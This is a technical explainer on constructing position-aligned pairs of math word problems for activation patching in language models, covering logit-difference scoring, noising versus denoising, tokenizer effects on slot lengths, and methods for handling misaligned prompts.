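# Building token-aligned pairs of math word problems for activation patching

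## What does activation patching do with a pair of word problems?

Activation patching is a method for finding which parts of a language model carry a particular piece of information. The experimenter runs the model on two nearly identical texts, copies one internal state from the first run into the second, and checks whether the model's answer changes. Arithmetic word problems suit this method because changing one word can change the correct answer without changing the rest of the text.

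### The parts of a model

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens. A token is a word, part of a word, a digit or a group of digits, and its place in the sequence is its position. Most current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and then revises that vector in a series of layers. The running vector at a position is the residual stream. Each layer changes it only by adding something to it. Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023), in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, write the step at position t and layer l as

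h(l, t) = h(l−1, t) + a(l, t) + m(l, t)

where h is the residual stream, a is the output of the layer's attention block and m is the output of its MLP layer. Applied layer after layer, the equation makes the final vector equal to the token's starting vector plus everything that any block has added along the way. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, treat this additive structure as central, since it lets researchers split a model's computation into contributions from separate parts.

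The attention block consists of several attention heads that work in parallel. At each position, a head computes a query vector and compares it with a key vector from every position it can attend to. It converts the resulting scores into weights that sum to one, then adds a weighted mix of information from those positions to the residual stream. Attention heads therefore move information between positions. In the models relevant here, a head can attend only to its own and earlier positions, so nothing at position 7 can influence position 6.

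An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer works on each position separately, without access to the others. It typically expands the vector at that position into a longer one, applies a non-linear function and compresses the result back to the original length. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) contrasts routing information across residual streams with processing it within one stream, as an MLP layer does.

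After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The token with the highest logit is the model's top prediction for the next token. A component is any part of the model that an experimenter can patch: a head, an attention block, an MLP layer, or the residual stream at one layer.

### A pair made from a template

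A template is a word problem with fixed wording and open slots. One template might run "[name] has [number] apples. She [verb] [number] apples. How many apples does [name] have now?" Filling the slots with Emma, 5, "buys" and 3 gives this problem:

"Emma has 5 apples. She buys 3 apples. How many apples does Emma have now?"

A word problem that uses "buys" with the numbers 5 and 3 has the answer 8. Replacing "buys" with "eats" changes the answer to 2, though every other word stays the same. Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?*, used this contrast to look for where a model works out which operation a problem needs. The clean prompt, here the one with "buys", is the prompt on which the experimenter wants to explain the model's behaviour. The corrupted prompt is the altered version. It is still correct English; "corrupted" means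 only that it lacks the information under study.

Suppose, for simplicity, that each word, digit and punctuation mark is one token. The verb is then at position 7 and the closing question mark at position 18 in both prompts, so a state from one run can replace the corresponding state in the other. A real prompt also has to lead the model to give the number next, which Stolfo and colleagues do by putting two solved examples before the question. The model has to answer immediately, without writing out its working, because standard patching examines the prediction of a single token.

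### Three runs

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes the procedure as three runs. In the clean run, the model reads the "buys" problem and the experimenter stores its internal states. In the corrupted run, the model reads the "eats" problem and the experimenter records the logits. In the patched run, the model reads the "eats" problem again, but the experimenter replaces the state of one chosen component with its stored state from the clean run. The model then computes everything downstream as usual. If this shifts the model's prediction towards 8, the stored state carried information that distinguishes buying from eating.

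The experimenter repeats the third run for each component of interest and maps the effects. Two of these effects are known in advance. Overwriting the residual stream at position 7 before the first layer turns "eats" back into "buys", which fully restores the clean answer. Overwriting it at the final position after the last layer also fully restores the clean answer, because the logits depend only on that vector. Between these two points, the information has to move from the verb to the end of the text, which only attention heads can do, and the experiment is meant to find the route it takes.

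How finely to search depends on how much computation the search takes. The much-studied early model GPT-2 small has only 144 attention heads, so an experimenter can patch each in turn. Stolfo and colleagues judged that patching every neuron becomes impractical in models with billions of parameters, so they patched whole attention blocks and MLP layers at each token. In their practical guide *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) recommend starting with coarse components such as the residual stream, then moving to finer ones.

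Activation patching comes from causal mediation analysis, which measures how much of a treatment's effect passes through an intermediate variable. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) applied this analysis to language models by changing "nurse" to "man" in sentences such as "The nurse said that" and treating neurons and attention heads as the intermediate variables. Studies of circuits, which are small sets of components that reproduce most of a model's behaviour on a task, then used the method on templated sentences. A notable example, *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), found 26 attention heads behind indirect object identification, the task of completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

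### Scoring a patch

A patch rarely flips an answer cleanly, so experimenters need a graded measure. The usual one is the logit difference, the logit of the clean answer minus the logit of the corrupted answer:

logit difference = logit("8") − logit("2")

The order stays the same in all three runs. A positive value means that the model prefers 8, a negative value that it prefers 2. The patching effect places the patched run on a scale between the other two:

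patching effect = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Each term is the logit difference in the run of that name. A patch that changes nothing scores 0, and one that fully restores the clean preference scores 1. The logits in the following table are invented to show the arithmetic.

| Run | Logit of "8" | Logit of "2" | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean ("buys") | 18 | 14 | 4 |
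| Corrupted ("eats") | 13 | 15 | −2 |
| Patched ("eats", with one clean state) | 16 | 15 | 1 |

The patching effect is (1 − (−2)) / (4 − (−2)) = 3/6 = 0.5, so the patch closes half of the gap between the corrupted and clean runs. That is enough to make 8 more likely than 2 again. A logit difference of d corresponds to odds of e to the power d, so the invented model's odds of 8 over 2 are about 55 to 1 in the clean run, 1 to 7 in the corrupted run, and 2.7 to 1 after the patch.

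The ratio can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. A component that pushes towards the wrong answer can score below zero, and Wang and colleagues found heads that consistently worked against the correct name. The ratio also becomes unstable when the clean and corrupted runs barely differ. Cheng and colleagues compute it for each pair and average over pairs. *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction* (2026) also applies the formula to models that answer questions about images.

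Heimersheim and Nanda give two reasons for preferring logit differences to the probability of the right answer. First, the residual stream is a sum, so a component can easily add a fixed amount to a logit difference, whereas the same addition may raise a probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on its starting value. Second, the subtraction cancels anything that raises both answers' logits equally. For example, a component that only signals that a number comes next raises the logits for 8 and 2 equally, so it doesn't affect the difference. The two measures can give very different pictures of the same model. In Wang and colleagues' tests, GPT-2 small gave the correct name a higher logit than the other name in 99.3% of sentences, with a mean logit difference of 3.56, but gave the correct name an average probability of only 49%.

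The logit difference can rise only because the corrupted answer's logit falls, a weakness that Heimersheim and Nanda also point out. Suppose a different patch in the invented example leaves the logit of "8" at 13 and lowers the logit of "2" from 15 to 12. The logit difference is again 1 and the patching effect again 0.5, but this patch has not restored any of the addition. It may only have disrupted the model's computation of the corrupted answer. Looking at the two logits separately shows which one changed.

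### Restoring and breaking

Researchers call copying clean states into a corrupted run denoising, even when, as here, the corrupted prompt is an ordinary sentence and not a clean one with random noise added. It tests whether one clean state is sufficient to restore the clean answer while the rest of the run starts from "eats". Noising is the reverse. It copies a corrupted state into the clean run to test whether the clean version of that state is necessary for the clean answer. The natural score for noising is the share of the gap between the clean and corrupted runs that opens up, (clean − patched) / (clean − corrupted), where 1 means that the clean preference has gone completely.

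The two directions can give different results, as Heimersheim and Nanda show with a toy circuit. Applied to the apple problem, the circuit would have two heads, A and B, that both move information about the verb to the final position, where a later component C uses it.

If C needs both heads in order to add, restoring only A has no effect because B still outputs "eats", and restoring only B fails for the same reason. Denoising therefore finds only C, while noising finds all three, because corrupting either head is enough to break the addition. If C needs only one of the two heads, corrupting A has no effect while B still outputs "buys", so noising misses both heads and denoising finds them. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) keeps the circuits found by noising and denoising separate for this reason.

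Redundancy of the second kind occurs in trained models. Wang and colleagues found backup heads in GPT-2 small that take over copying the name when researchers disable the heads that normally do it. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which such backups compensated for about 70% of the lost contribution, so the original component looked much less important than it was, though its effect was still detectable. In other cases the two patching directions agree. Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026), in *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, measured both directions on logic puzzles. They found that patching about 3% of a model's heads at the position where it makes a decision restored most of the clean behaviour in one direction and removed most of it in the other.

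"Sufficient" is also a weaker claim than it seems. A state taken from a late layer of the clean run already includes the results of clean components in earlier layers. If an MLP layer near the end writes "8" into the residual stream, transplanting its output can restore the answer almost alone, even though earlier heads had to supply the numbers and the operation. The high score shows that the information is present in that output, not that the MLP layer computed the answer by itself.

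A related limit is that effects measured by patching one head at a time may not add up. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, point out that if patching one head moves the logit difference by 0.5, the experiment generally doesn't show whether that head would still contribute 0.5 after another head had changed. They tested this on one connection in Wang and colleagues' circuit by changing both heads, and the effect shifted by only 2.62% of its typical size in the median run. This is reassuring for that connection, but others would need their own tests.

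### What a pair can reveal

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a patch as a test of whether the clean state "carries the information that the corrupted run lost". So patching can reveal only components whose state differs between the two prompts in a way that affects the answer.

Both conditions matter in the apple problem. The number 5 is at position 3, before the verb. Heads attend only backwards, so the states at that position are the same in both runs at every layer. Patching them therefore has exactly zero effect, although no model could solve the problem without the 5. Patching can detect a head that copies the 5 to the end of the text only to the extent that the verb changes what the head copies or how strongly. The second condition rules out other components. Some states may well encode that buying involves a shop and eating involves a meal. Those states differ between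 the runs, but patching them leaves the score at zero unless a later component uses them to favour 8 over 2.

Heimersheim and Nanda show that the components activation patching finds depend on the choice of the second prompt. For example, pairing "The Colosseum is in" with an Italian version exposes components that track the language of the text, while pairing it with "The Louvre is in" exposes components that deal with the landmark. Neither pair can identify components that register something common to both prompts, such as the fact that the sentence is about a location.

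An effect of zero is therefore weak evidence that a component is unused. In the "buys" and "eats" pair, the component may just handle the numbers, which are the same in both problems. Finding that component requires a pair in which the numbers change.

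## Why must the two prompts match position by position?

A patching program identifies each state by its layer and position number, without checking what the word at that position does. If position 7 holds a verb in one prompt and a number in the other, the program still copies the state from one to the other and returns a score that doesn't reveal the mismatch.

### Three conditions

The least strict requirement is that both prompts have the same number of tokens, so that every position in one has a counterpart in the other.

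Matching roles is stricter. Each position must serve the same purpose in both prompts, so if position 8 holds the number of apples bought in one, it holds the number of apples eaten in the other. A pair that meets this condition is token-aligned. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to whole datasets. It calls a dataset fully position-aligned if all examples have the same number of tokens and each position has the same meaning throughout. One such dataset consists of prompts like "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", which a model has to complete with a later year.

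The strictest condition, confined differences, keeps matching roles and also limits where the tokens may differ. Let x(i) be the token at position i of the clean prompt and x′(i) the token at position i of the corrupted prompt. The set of positions where they differ is

D = { i : x(i) ≠ x′(i) }

Let S be the set of positions of the slots that the experimenter declared as changing. D must be a subset of S. In the "buys" and "eats" pair, both sets contain only position 7.

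A pair can have matching roles and still fail this condition. Suppose the corrupted prompt is "Grace has 5 pears. She eats 3 pears. How many pears does Grace have now?" while the clean prompt is still about Emma buying apples. Every position has the same role as before, but D is now {1, 4, 7, 9, 13, 15}, because the name and fruit differ as well as the verb. An effect at position 4 could come from the switch from apples to pears, which has nothing to do with addition or subtraction.

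### A pair with equal length and shifted roles

Equal length is easy to test by computer, but two prompts of the same length can still have a number in different positions, as in a template pair from Cheng and colleagues. Both templates begin "[name] has x apples" and end by asking how many apples the person has now. The addition template has "They get y more apples" in the middle, and the subtraction template has "They give away y apples". Both middle sentences have five words, but y is the third word in the addition template's sentence and the fourth in the subtraction template's.

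The table sets y to 3, treats each word as one token and counts places within the sentence. The last two rows show the sentence the model in effect reads if the experimenter patches one place at the input to the first layer, where each state still represents a single token.

| Place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | They | get | 3 | more | apples |
| Corrupted | They | give | away | 3 | apples |
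| Corrupted, place 3 patched | They | give | 3 | 3 | apples |
| Corrupted, place 4 patched | They | give | away | more | apples |

Patching position 3 copies the number onto "away", so the corrupted run loses half of its verb and has the number twice. Patching position 4 copies "more" onto the number, which removes the number from the problem.

The second case can produce a convincing false result. Suppose the clean logit difference is 4 and the corrupted one is −2, as in the earlier invented example. Without the second number, the model may have no preference between the two answers, so the logit difference rises from −2 to 0. The patching effect is then (0 − (−2)) / (4 − (−2)) = 0.33. The patch appears to have restored a third of the addition, but it has only made the subtraction impossible.

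The mismatch remains in deeper layers, even though the copied states there no longer stand for single words. At position 3, the model has just processed a number in the clean sentence, but in the corrupted sentence it has just processed the verb phrase "give away" and has not yet reached the number.

Using one-word verbs fixes the pair, since "They find 3 apples" and "They lose 3 apples" differ only at place 2. Two-word verbs also work if both prompts use them, as in "They pick up 3 apples" and "They give away 3 apples". The declared slot then covers places 2 and 3, and the number is at place 4 in both prompts.

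Each slot should cover only one role, because otherwise a misaligned pair can pass the test that D lies inside S. If an experimenter treated everything between "They" and "apples" as one slot, the original "get more" and "give away" pair would pass because all their differences fall inside it, even though the roles within the slot would still be shifted.

The mismatch did not harm Cheng and colleagues' experiments, because they patched only the last position, where both prompts end in the same way. It would matter to anyone who reused their templates to patch at the verb or the numbers. Some of their other pairs match less closely. One pairs "A relative sends them y more stuffed animals" with "They give y stuffed animals to a younger sibling", which has a different number of words.

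### Two results that follow from causal attention

Attention in these models is causal, meaning that heads never read from later positions. Two useful facts follow for any pair of equal length.

If the first differing token is at position k, patching any earlier position has no effect, as with the number 5 in the apple problem. The tokens before position k are the same in both prompts, so their states before the first layer are the same. At these positions, every layer takes only identical states as input and adds identical vectors. Each clean state is therefore an exact copy of the state it replaces.

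In the "buys" and "eats" problem, this covers positions 1 to 6, a third of the prompt. It also covers any solved examples before the question, as long as they are the same in both prompts. An experimenter can leave all these positions out of the search, which saves a good deal of computation when the examples are longer than the problem.

Patching the residual stream at every position of one layer restores the clean output completely. The layers after layer l depend only on the residual stream at l, so if every vector in it comes from the clean run, they repeat the clean computation and the patching effect is exactly 1 for any l. The states before position k already agree in the two runs, so patching from k to the end is enough.

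A score that is always 1 doesn't show where in the model the relevant computation happens. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, call patching the residual stream at all positions "uninformative" for this reason, and patch it only at the last token before the model's choice. Patching the output of a single attention block or MLP layer at every position doesn't guarantee a score of 1, because it replaces only what that component adds to the stream, and the rest still comes from the corrupted run. Such patches can therefore be informative, and Rios-Sialer and colleagues use them in a separate experiment, on pairs they built to be exactly 34 tokens long.

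Both facts make good tests of the code. Apart from tiny rounding errors, the effect should be 0 when patching before the first difference and 1 when patching the whole stream. Any other value points to a mistake, such as a start-of-text token in only one of the runs. But the "get more" and "give away" pair passes both tests because its prompts have the same length and the same beginning. Only comparing the tokens themselves shows that the number has moved.

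Between the first difference and the end of the prompt, a token-aligned pair lets researchers map the effects of patching by layer and position. Such a map requires each position to be the same place in both runs. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) made these maps for a 10-layer model without MLP layers, which they trained on number sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8, 10. They altered some numbers in each sequence without changing the number that should come next, then restored clean states position by position. At the first layer, the altered positions had about 20 times the effect of the unaltered ones. By the fourth or fifth layer, the unaltered positions had the larger effect, and late in the model nearly all of the effect was at the final position. The researchers found the same shift in larger pretrained language models, at depths that varied by task.

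### When the prompts do not align

Ordinary wording often breaks the alignment, and researchers have dealt with this in several ways. The table gives the assumption behind each method and its main weakness.

| Method | Assumption | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Discard unaligned pairs | The remaining pairs are typical | The results cover only a narrow range of wording |
| Pad the shorter text | Padding leaves the model's computation unchanged | The padding changes the answer |
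| Corrupt with noise instead of words | The noisy run still resembles normal processing | The model enters states that no real text produces |
| Map positions between shared anchors | Words between two anchors correspond in order and spacing | A state lands on a word with another role |
| Copy many positions into one | A state keeps its meaning when it moves | The effect comes partly from the move |
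| Patch the last position only | The final state is the one of interest | Earlier steps stay hidden |
| Add up scores over spans with the same role | The spans come in the same order in every prompt | A span merges positions that do different work |

Discarding mismatched pairs is the simplest method and the only one that leaves the patching procedure unchanged. Garg and Beck damaged the prompts of pretrained models by deleting words, replacing words, shuffling letters within words or inserting irrelevant sentences. Because patching needs token-aligned sequences, they patched only the prompts with replaced words or shuffled letters. Their position maps therefore don't cover deletion, which was one of the two most harmful kinds of damage in their tests. With word problems, discarding would remove many natural phrases such as "give away" wherever the other verb is a single word, and the remaining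 pairs would overrepresent short, common verbs.

### Padding and noise

Padding adds meaningless tokens to the shorter text until both are the same length. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) needed it in *From Reasoning to Answer* because they studied distilled DeepSeek R1 models, which are smaller models trained to write out their reasoning as R1 does. In one of their pairs, the question was whether 5 or 6 is the correct number of sides, for a pentagon in one prompt and a hexagon in the other. The questions were nearly identical, but each prompt also included everything the model had written in response, and two pieces of freely written reasoning rarely have the same length or layout.

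The researchers ended the reasoning and the answer with standard phrases, then added padding tokens to the left of each segment so that corresponding segments were equally long and the closing phrases lined up. This made the whole prompts equal in length, but tokens at the same position had matching roles only in the closing phrases. The researchers therefore patched only the tokens of the reasoning's closing phrase and a few tokens at the end of the answer. In the pentagon example, patching the token in the reasoning that gave the answer closed up to about half of the gap between the corrupted and clean runs.

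Padding tokens are unusual in the middle of a text, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they may change the model's answer, so they dropped samples whose logit difference had an absolute value above 5 after alignment. This filter removes extreme scores, but a prompt could still pass if its answer had changed from 5 to 6 by a modest logit margin. Comparing each prompt's answer and logit difference with and without the padding would be a more direct check. In a short word problem, an experimenter can usually avoid padding by choosing "pick up" to match "give away", so that the added token belongs in the sentence.

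Experimenters can also avoid the alignment problem by using the same text in both runs. They run the clean prompt again with random (Gaussian) noise added to the vectors of selected tokens, so the positions match automatically. Zhang and Nanda suggest noise as an alternative where token alignment fails or no comparable replacement token exists. They also found evidence that noise puts the model's internal processing outside its normal range, so a patch may partly measure recovery from a disturbance that no real sentence would cause. In word problems, noise on "buys" also hides the operation without specifying another one, whereas replacing it with "eats" changes the operation to subtraction and gives a definite wrong answer to compare with.

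### Copying between different positions

Instead of changing the prompts, an experimenter can change where each state goes. Rios-Sialer and colleagues did this in a study of how a model chooses between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later. Their main prompts have labelled sections, such as SITUATION, TASK and CONSTRAINT, but different deadlines and sums of money take different numbers of tokens. The researchers located the section labels in both prompts, along with smaller landmarks such as the reward amounts, and used them as anchors. Between two anchors they spaced the positions proportionally. If a stretch runs from position a to b in one prompt and from a′ to b′ in the other, position p goes to

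p′ = a′ + (p − a) / (b − a) × (b′ − a′)

The formula accounts for distance but not meaning. Suppose "They find 3 apples" is the source, "They give away 3 apples" is the destination, and the anchors are "They" and "apples". The number is at place 3 in the source, so its destination is 1 + (2/3) × 4 = 3.67. Rounding to the nearest place gives place 4, which is the number, but rounding down gives place 3, which is "away". Making the number an anchor removes the ambiguity, and this is easy with a template because the experimenter already knows where the slots are.

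Anchors help less when a section of one prompt has no counterpart in the other. In an example from Rios-Sialer and colleagues, the clean prompt sets a deadline of 8 months in its CONSTRAINT section, at positions 83 to 106. The corrupted prompt has no deadline, and the alignment paired those positions with its ACTION section. Copying states from the corrupted run into the clean run did the most damage at around positions 95 to 105, and the researchers conclude that the model stores the deadline there. This is plausible because the words "8 months" are in that stretch, but the patch also inserted states from an unrelated part of the prompt, which could have caused some of the damage. A corrupted prompt with a different deadline in the same section would separate the two explanations.

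Copying a complete state carries over more than the property under study, even when the position is right. *Time in the Residual Stream* (2026) compares full patches with patches that transfer only the part of a state along a single direction associated with time horizon. In the models with the clearest trend, that direction accounted for much of the full patch's effect in early and middle layers, but progressively less towards the output. The paper attributes the decline to the other content in a full patch, including the particular words, their positions and the length of the text. However, the trend ran in opposite directions in neighbouring sizes of the Qwen models. Restricting a patch to one direction can reduce the harm from imperfect alignment, but the experimenter has to know the direction first.

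Another option for phrases of unequal length is to average the model's states over each phrase and patch the average. *From Semantics to Readout* (2026) does this for phrases in questions to a model that finds when a sound occurs in a recording. "Find" and "give away" would then each yield one vector. However, the average for "give away" mixes what the model computed at the two words, and it may not resemble a state the model would produce at either.

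The prompts differ much more when one includes written reasoning and the other goes straight to the answer. Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026) studied this contrast in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, using 32 short word problems from the SVAMP dataset and the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B. Most words of the reasoning have no sensible counterpart in the direct prompt, and the researchers did not try to find one. They copied the output of one attention head at one reasoning token into the position immediately after "The answer is" in the direct prompt, and repeated this for every reasoning token and every head. Only the phrase "The answer is" had to match. They then tagged each reasoning token by part of speech (noun, verb, number and so on) and averaged the effects within each group to decide which heads to patch together.

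The method assumes that a head's output still makes sense when moved to another position. A head's output at the word "friends" helps predict what follows "friends", and the patch adds that output where the model is about to give a number. Dura and colleagues included two controls. Random vectors did not reproduce the shift towards the behaviour with reasoning, so the effect was not just a response to interference. States from the reasoning about a different problem produced some of the shift, but less than states from the same problem. Part of the effect therefore can't depend on the numbers in the problem, and may reflect something more general, such as a tendency to give a worked-out answer.

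Patching single heads had little effect, so the researchers selected three heads for each part of speech and patched them together. With written reasoning, the model solved 21 of the 32 problems, but it solved none when they disabled the heads chosen by one of their two measures. It solved 12 when they disabled randomly selected heads, but only 4 when they disabled heads selected for their response to random vectors, so the selection may partly favour heads that are sensitive to any change. Dura and colleagues note that grouping by labels other than parts of speech could also change the ranking of heads.

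The most cautious way to handle unequal prompts is to patch only the last position, as Cheng and colleagues did with word problems. The last position has the same role in any two prompts that end the same way, even if their earlier text differs. Patching it can show at which layer information about the operation or the numbers arrives there, but not which earlier position the information came from or what the model did with it on the way. In Garg and Beck's maps, for instance, it would miss the early layers, where restoring the altered positions has the largest effect.

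### Spans defined by role

Haklay and colleagues propose a more systematic solution for datasets in which the same role takes up different numbers of tokens. They divide every prompt into spans, label each span by its role, and call the set of labels a schema. For example, "War" in one prompt and "Black Plague" in another are both labeled as the subject. Using a fast approximation to patching, they score each connection between components at individual tokens, add up the scores of all connections that run between the same two spans, and average over the prompts. The same labels can also be used for several templates at once.

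Their results show why it helps to score each position separately. If a connection has a large positive score at one position and a large negative score at another, adding the scores makes the connection look unimportant. On the task of completing a sentence with the right name in GPT-2 small, the researchers ranked connections with and without this cancellation. The top 1% of the two rankings differed in 17.1% of entries, compared with 3.9% when the researchers applied one method to different samples of the data. On the task with years, circuits that distinguished positions matched the model about as well as circuits that didn't, and used orders of magnitude fewer connections.

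Scores can still cancel within a span, so the boundaries matter. For the four-digit years, a human-made schema separated the first two digits from the last two, while one made by a language model put all four in one span. Small circuits based on the single span reproduced the original model's behaviour less well, although larger ones did better. Haklay and colleagues point out that there is no agreed standard for a good schema. Their method also requires the same spans in the same order in every prompt, so a dataset could not mix "Emma buys 3 apples" with "3 apples are what Emma buys".

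Spans make it possible to compare different pairs, but the two prompts within a pair must still align, because the score of each connection depends on subtracting the clean state from the corrupted state at the same position. A set of word problems can therefore use "find" and "lose" in some pairs and "pick up" and "give away" in others, as long as the two verbs in each pair have the same number of tokens.

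## Which names, objects and verbs can fill the slots?

The number of tokens in a word depends on the character before it, its capitalization, any suffix and the model's tokenizer. A name that fits one template can therefore take an extra token in another and shift every token after it.

### One word, several token counts

Most tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens, attach a space to the word that follows it, so "Emma" at the start of a text and " Emma" in the middle of a sentence are different strings with separate entries in the vocabulary. The two forms can also differ in how many tokens they take. In *Explicit Boundary Markers for Subword Vocabularies*, Land and Meister (2026) counted 5,178 words that cl100k, an OpenAI tokenizer, encodes as a single token in one form and two or more in the other. For example, "together" can be one token after a space but "to" plus "gether"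 without one.

The apple problem has this difficulty. It begins "Emma has 5 apples" and ends "How many apples does Emma have now?" The first "Emma" opens the text and the second follows a space, so the model receives different tokens for the same name. With a rarer name, the first mention might take two tokens and the second only one. If the prompt starts with "Problem:" and a space, both mentions follow a space and are tokenized the same way. A line break instead of that space may not work, because some tokenizers turn line breaks into ordinary spaces and others preserve them, as *TokSuite* (2025) describes.

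Tokenizers usually store "The", "the" and "THE" separately, so a word can have up to six forms, counting each with and without a leading space. Of the 3,784 common English words that cl100k stores whole, only 771 have all six. *What do tokens know about their characters* (2022) reports that in one tokenizer, "signature" and "Signature" are each one token after a space but two without it, while "SIGNATURE" is two tokens either way. An object name that is one token in the middle of a sentence may therefore split when it begins a sentence.

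Two names with the same number of tokens might differ in the possessive, depending on the tokenizer. A tokenizer first cuts text into chunks by a fixed rule, then divides each chunk into tokens. According to *Peek2* (2026), the rule in cl100k, which Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 also use, handles contractions separately. It cuts "Emma's" into "Emma" and "'s". The rule for GPT-4o keeps such endings in the same chunk as the word (*Faster Superword Tokenization*, 2026). A tokenizer with this rule could learn a single token for a common name with its ending and still need several for a rare one.

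Finally, token vocabularies differ between models. In examples from *Attention is Case-Sensitive* (2026), "RUNNING" is one token in Gemma 2, two in Llama 3 and Gemma 3, and three in Mistral. *Nichelle and Nancy* (An and Rudinger, 2023) reports that "Nancy" is one token in BERT but "N" plus "ancy" in GPT-2. Neither piece includes a leading space, so GPT-2 may not split the name in the middle of a sentence, where a space comes before it.

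Looking up a word on its own is therefore not a reliable test. The experimenter has to fill the template, add any markers the model's chat format requires, tokenise the finished prompt and check which tokens each slot covers. Land and Meister propose a tokenizer that marks word boundaries explicitly, so that a whole word keeps the same form with or without a space before it, but they note that few modern language models use this kind of solution.

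### The vocabulary of one study

Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *The Validation Gap*, published the lists of words behind their word problems. They studied how four small models detect mistakes in worked solutions, and wrote eight templates for the purpose. One of them begins:

"[number] [object] belong to [person]. [pronoun] [verb] [number] additional ones. What's the total?"

The filled-in template could read "5 apples belong to Emily. She bought 8 additional ones. What's the total?" In the prompt, an instruction to look for mistakes comes before the problem, and a worked solution comes after it. The prompt ends where the model has to call the reasoning valid or invalid. The table shows the word slots.

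| Slot | Listed values | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 109 | Alice, Daniel, Emily, Jordan, Marcus |
| Pronoun | None listed | "He" and "she" fit the templates |
| Object | 64 | apples, notebooks, umbrellas, candles |
| Verb | 11 | bought, won, received, collected |
| Instruction | 12 | "Does the reasoning chain below have any mistakes?" |
| Pair of labels | 3 | "valid or invalid", "right or wrong" |

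The researchers kept a value only if each model tokenized it as a single token. Instructions are too long for that rule, so the researchers kept only instructions of equal token length. The answer labels also had to be single tokens, because the experiment scores the model's next token.

The published lists appear to contain candidates from before this filter was applied. The 12 instructions range from 11 to 15 words, not counting the labels, and nearly all the words are short and common, so the instructions are very unlikely to all have the same number of tokens. The object list includes "watermelons" and "bookshelves", which are unlikely to be single tokens in every model. Anyone who reuses the lists should therefore run the filter themselves.

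The two prompts in each of these pairs differ only in a number, so a two-token name would not misalign them. Names must still be a single token because the researchers averaged their scores at each position over 5,000 pairs per template. If some pairs had a longer name, the average for one position would mix the verb from some problems with the pronoun from others.

The rule still leaves plenty of variety. The study needed 6,000 pairs per template for each type of error, and the listed persons, objects and verbs allow 109 × 64 × 11 = 76,736 combinations, even without varying the numbers. Removing half of the objects would leave more than 38,000.

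### Words that depend on each other

A program that fills every slot independently will produce faulty English, and sometimes a problem without a definite answer. The simplest safeguard is to choose linked words together, for example by storing each name with its pronoun and each object with the verbs that suit it.

The most obvious constraint is that pronouns must match names. "Emily" takes "she" and "Daniel" takes "he", but "Jordan" and "Taylor", both on Bertolazzi and colleagues' list, work with either. Using "they" would avoid the problem but change verb forms elsewhere, since "she has" becomes "they have". Repeating the name removes the pronoun slot but makes the text stiffer.

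A name slot that occurs twice in a problem needs the same name both times, and each occurrence needs its own token check. One of the eight templates opens with the possessive, as in "Emily's collection", and later uses the plain form, which can pass the check even if the possessive fails. If a problem involves two people, the program also has to choose different names, and a pronoun may not distinguish between them. In "Emma gives Grace 3 apples. How many apples does she have now?", "she" could refer to either person.

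All 64 objects are plural, which suits every number except 1. Bertolazzi and colleagues used single digits with a two-digit sum, which allows 1 + 9 and would produce "1 apples belong to Emily". Leaving out 1 avoids the problem. "Clothes" is also a poor fit, because English speakers don't normally count clothes, so "5 clothes" sounds wrong with any verb.

Plural objects after a number also avoid the choice between "a" and "an". In a template with "She buys a [object]", replacing "pear" with "apple" also requires changing "a" to "an". Both articles are normally single tokens, so the positions still match, but the prompts differ at two positions instead of one. The article also comes before the noun, so it gives the model some information about the object before the noun appears. An experimenter who needs a singular object can choose both nouns from words that take the same article.

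Verbs have to suit the objects. All 11 verbs in the study describe getting something, so they work with nearly any object, although "accumulated headphones" is odd. The pair "buys" and "eats" allows fewer objects. Both verbs suit apples, but "eats 3 umbrellas" is so improbable that a patching effect at the verb could partly reflect the model's response to nonsense. The object list for that template should contain only food.

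### Words of two or more tokens

One-token names are the most convenient, but an experimenter could use only two-token names and still keep every later position fixed. Each name would then occupy two positions, so a map of patching effects would need to specify which one stands for the name.

Researchers usually choose a word's last token, which is the earliest position where the model can have read the whole word. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) gives the subject's final token its own category in a set of patching results on factual prompts such as "Paris is the capital of".

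In *What's in a Name?*, Mo, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied how models respond to invented drugs whose names span several tokens. They paired "dimicillin", for example, which has the ending of a real class of antibiotics, with meaningless names such as "dimiglimto". For patching, they kept only sets in which the names had the same number of tokens and so did the full prompts. Patching had a strong effect at the last token of the name in early and middle layers, roughly layers 2 to 10, and at the final token of the prompt in later layers.

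This supports the convention, but less strongly than it seems. Both names begin with "dimi", so if that beginning is split into the same tokens in both, patching those tokens can't have any effect. Mo and colleagues also ran the reverse comparison, in which the clean name had a real beginning and a meaningless ending. The effects were much weaker, so we can learn little from the experiment about where a model stores information from the beginning of a word.

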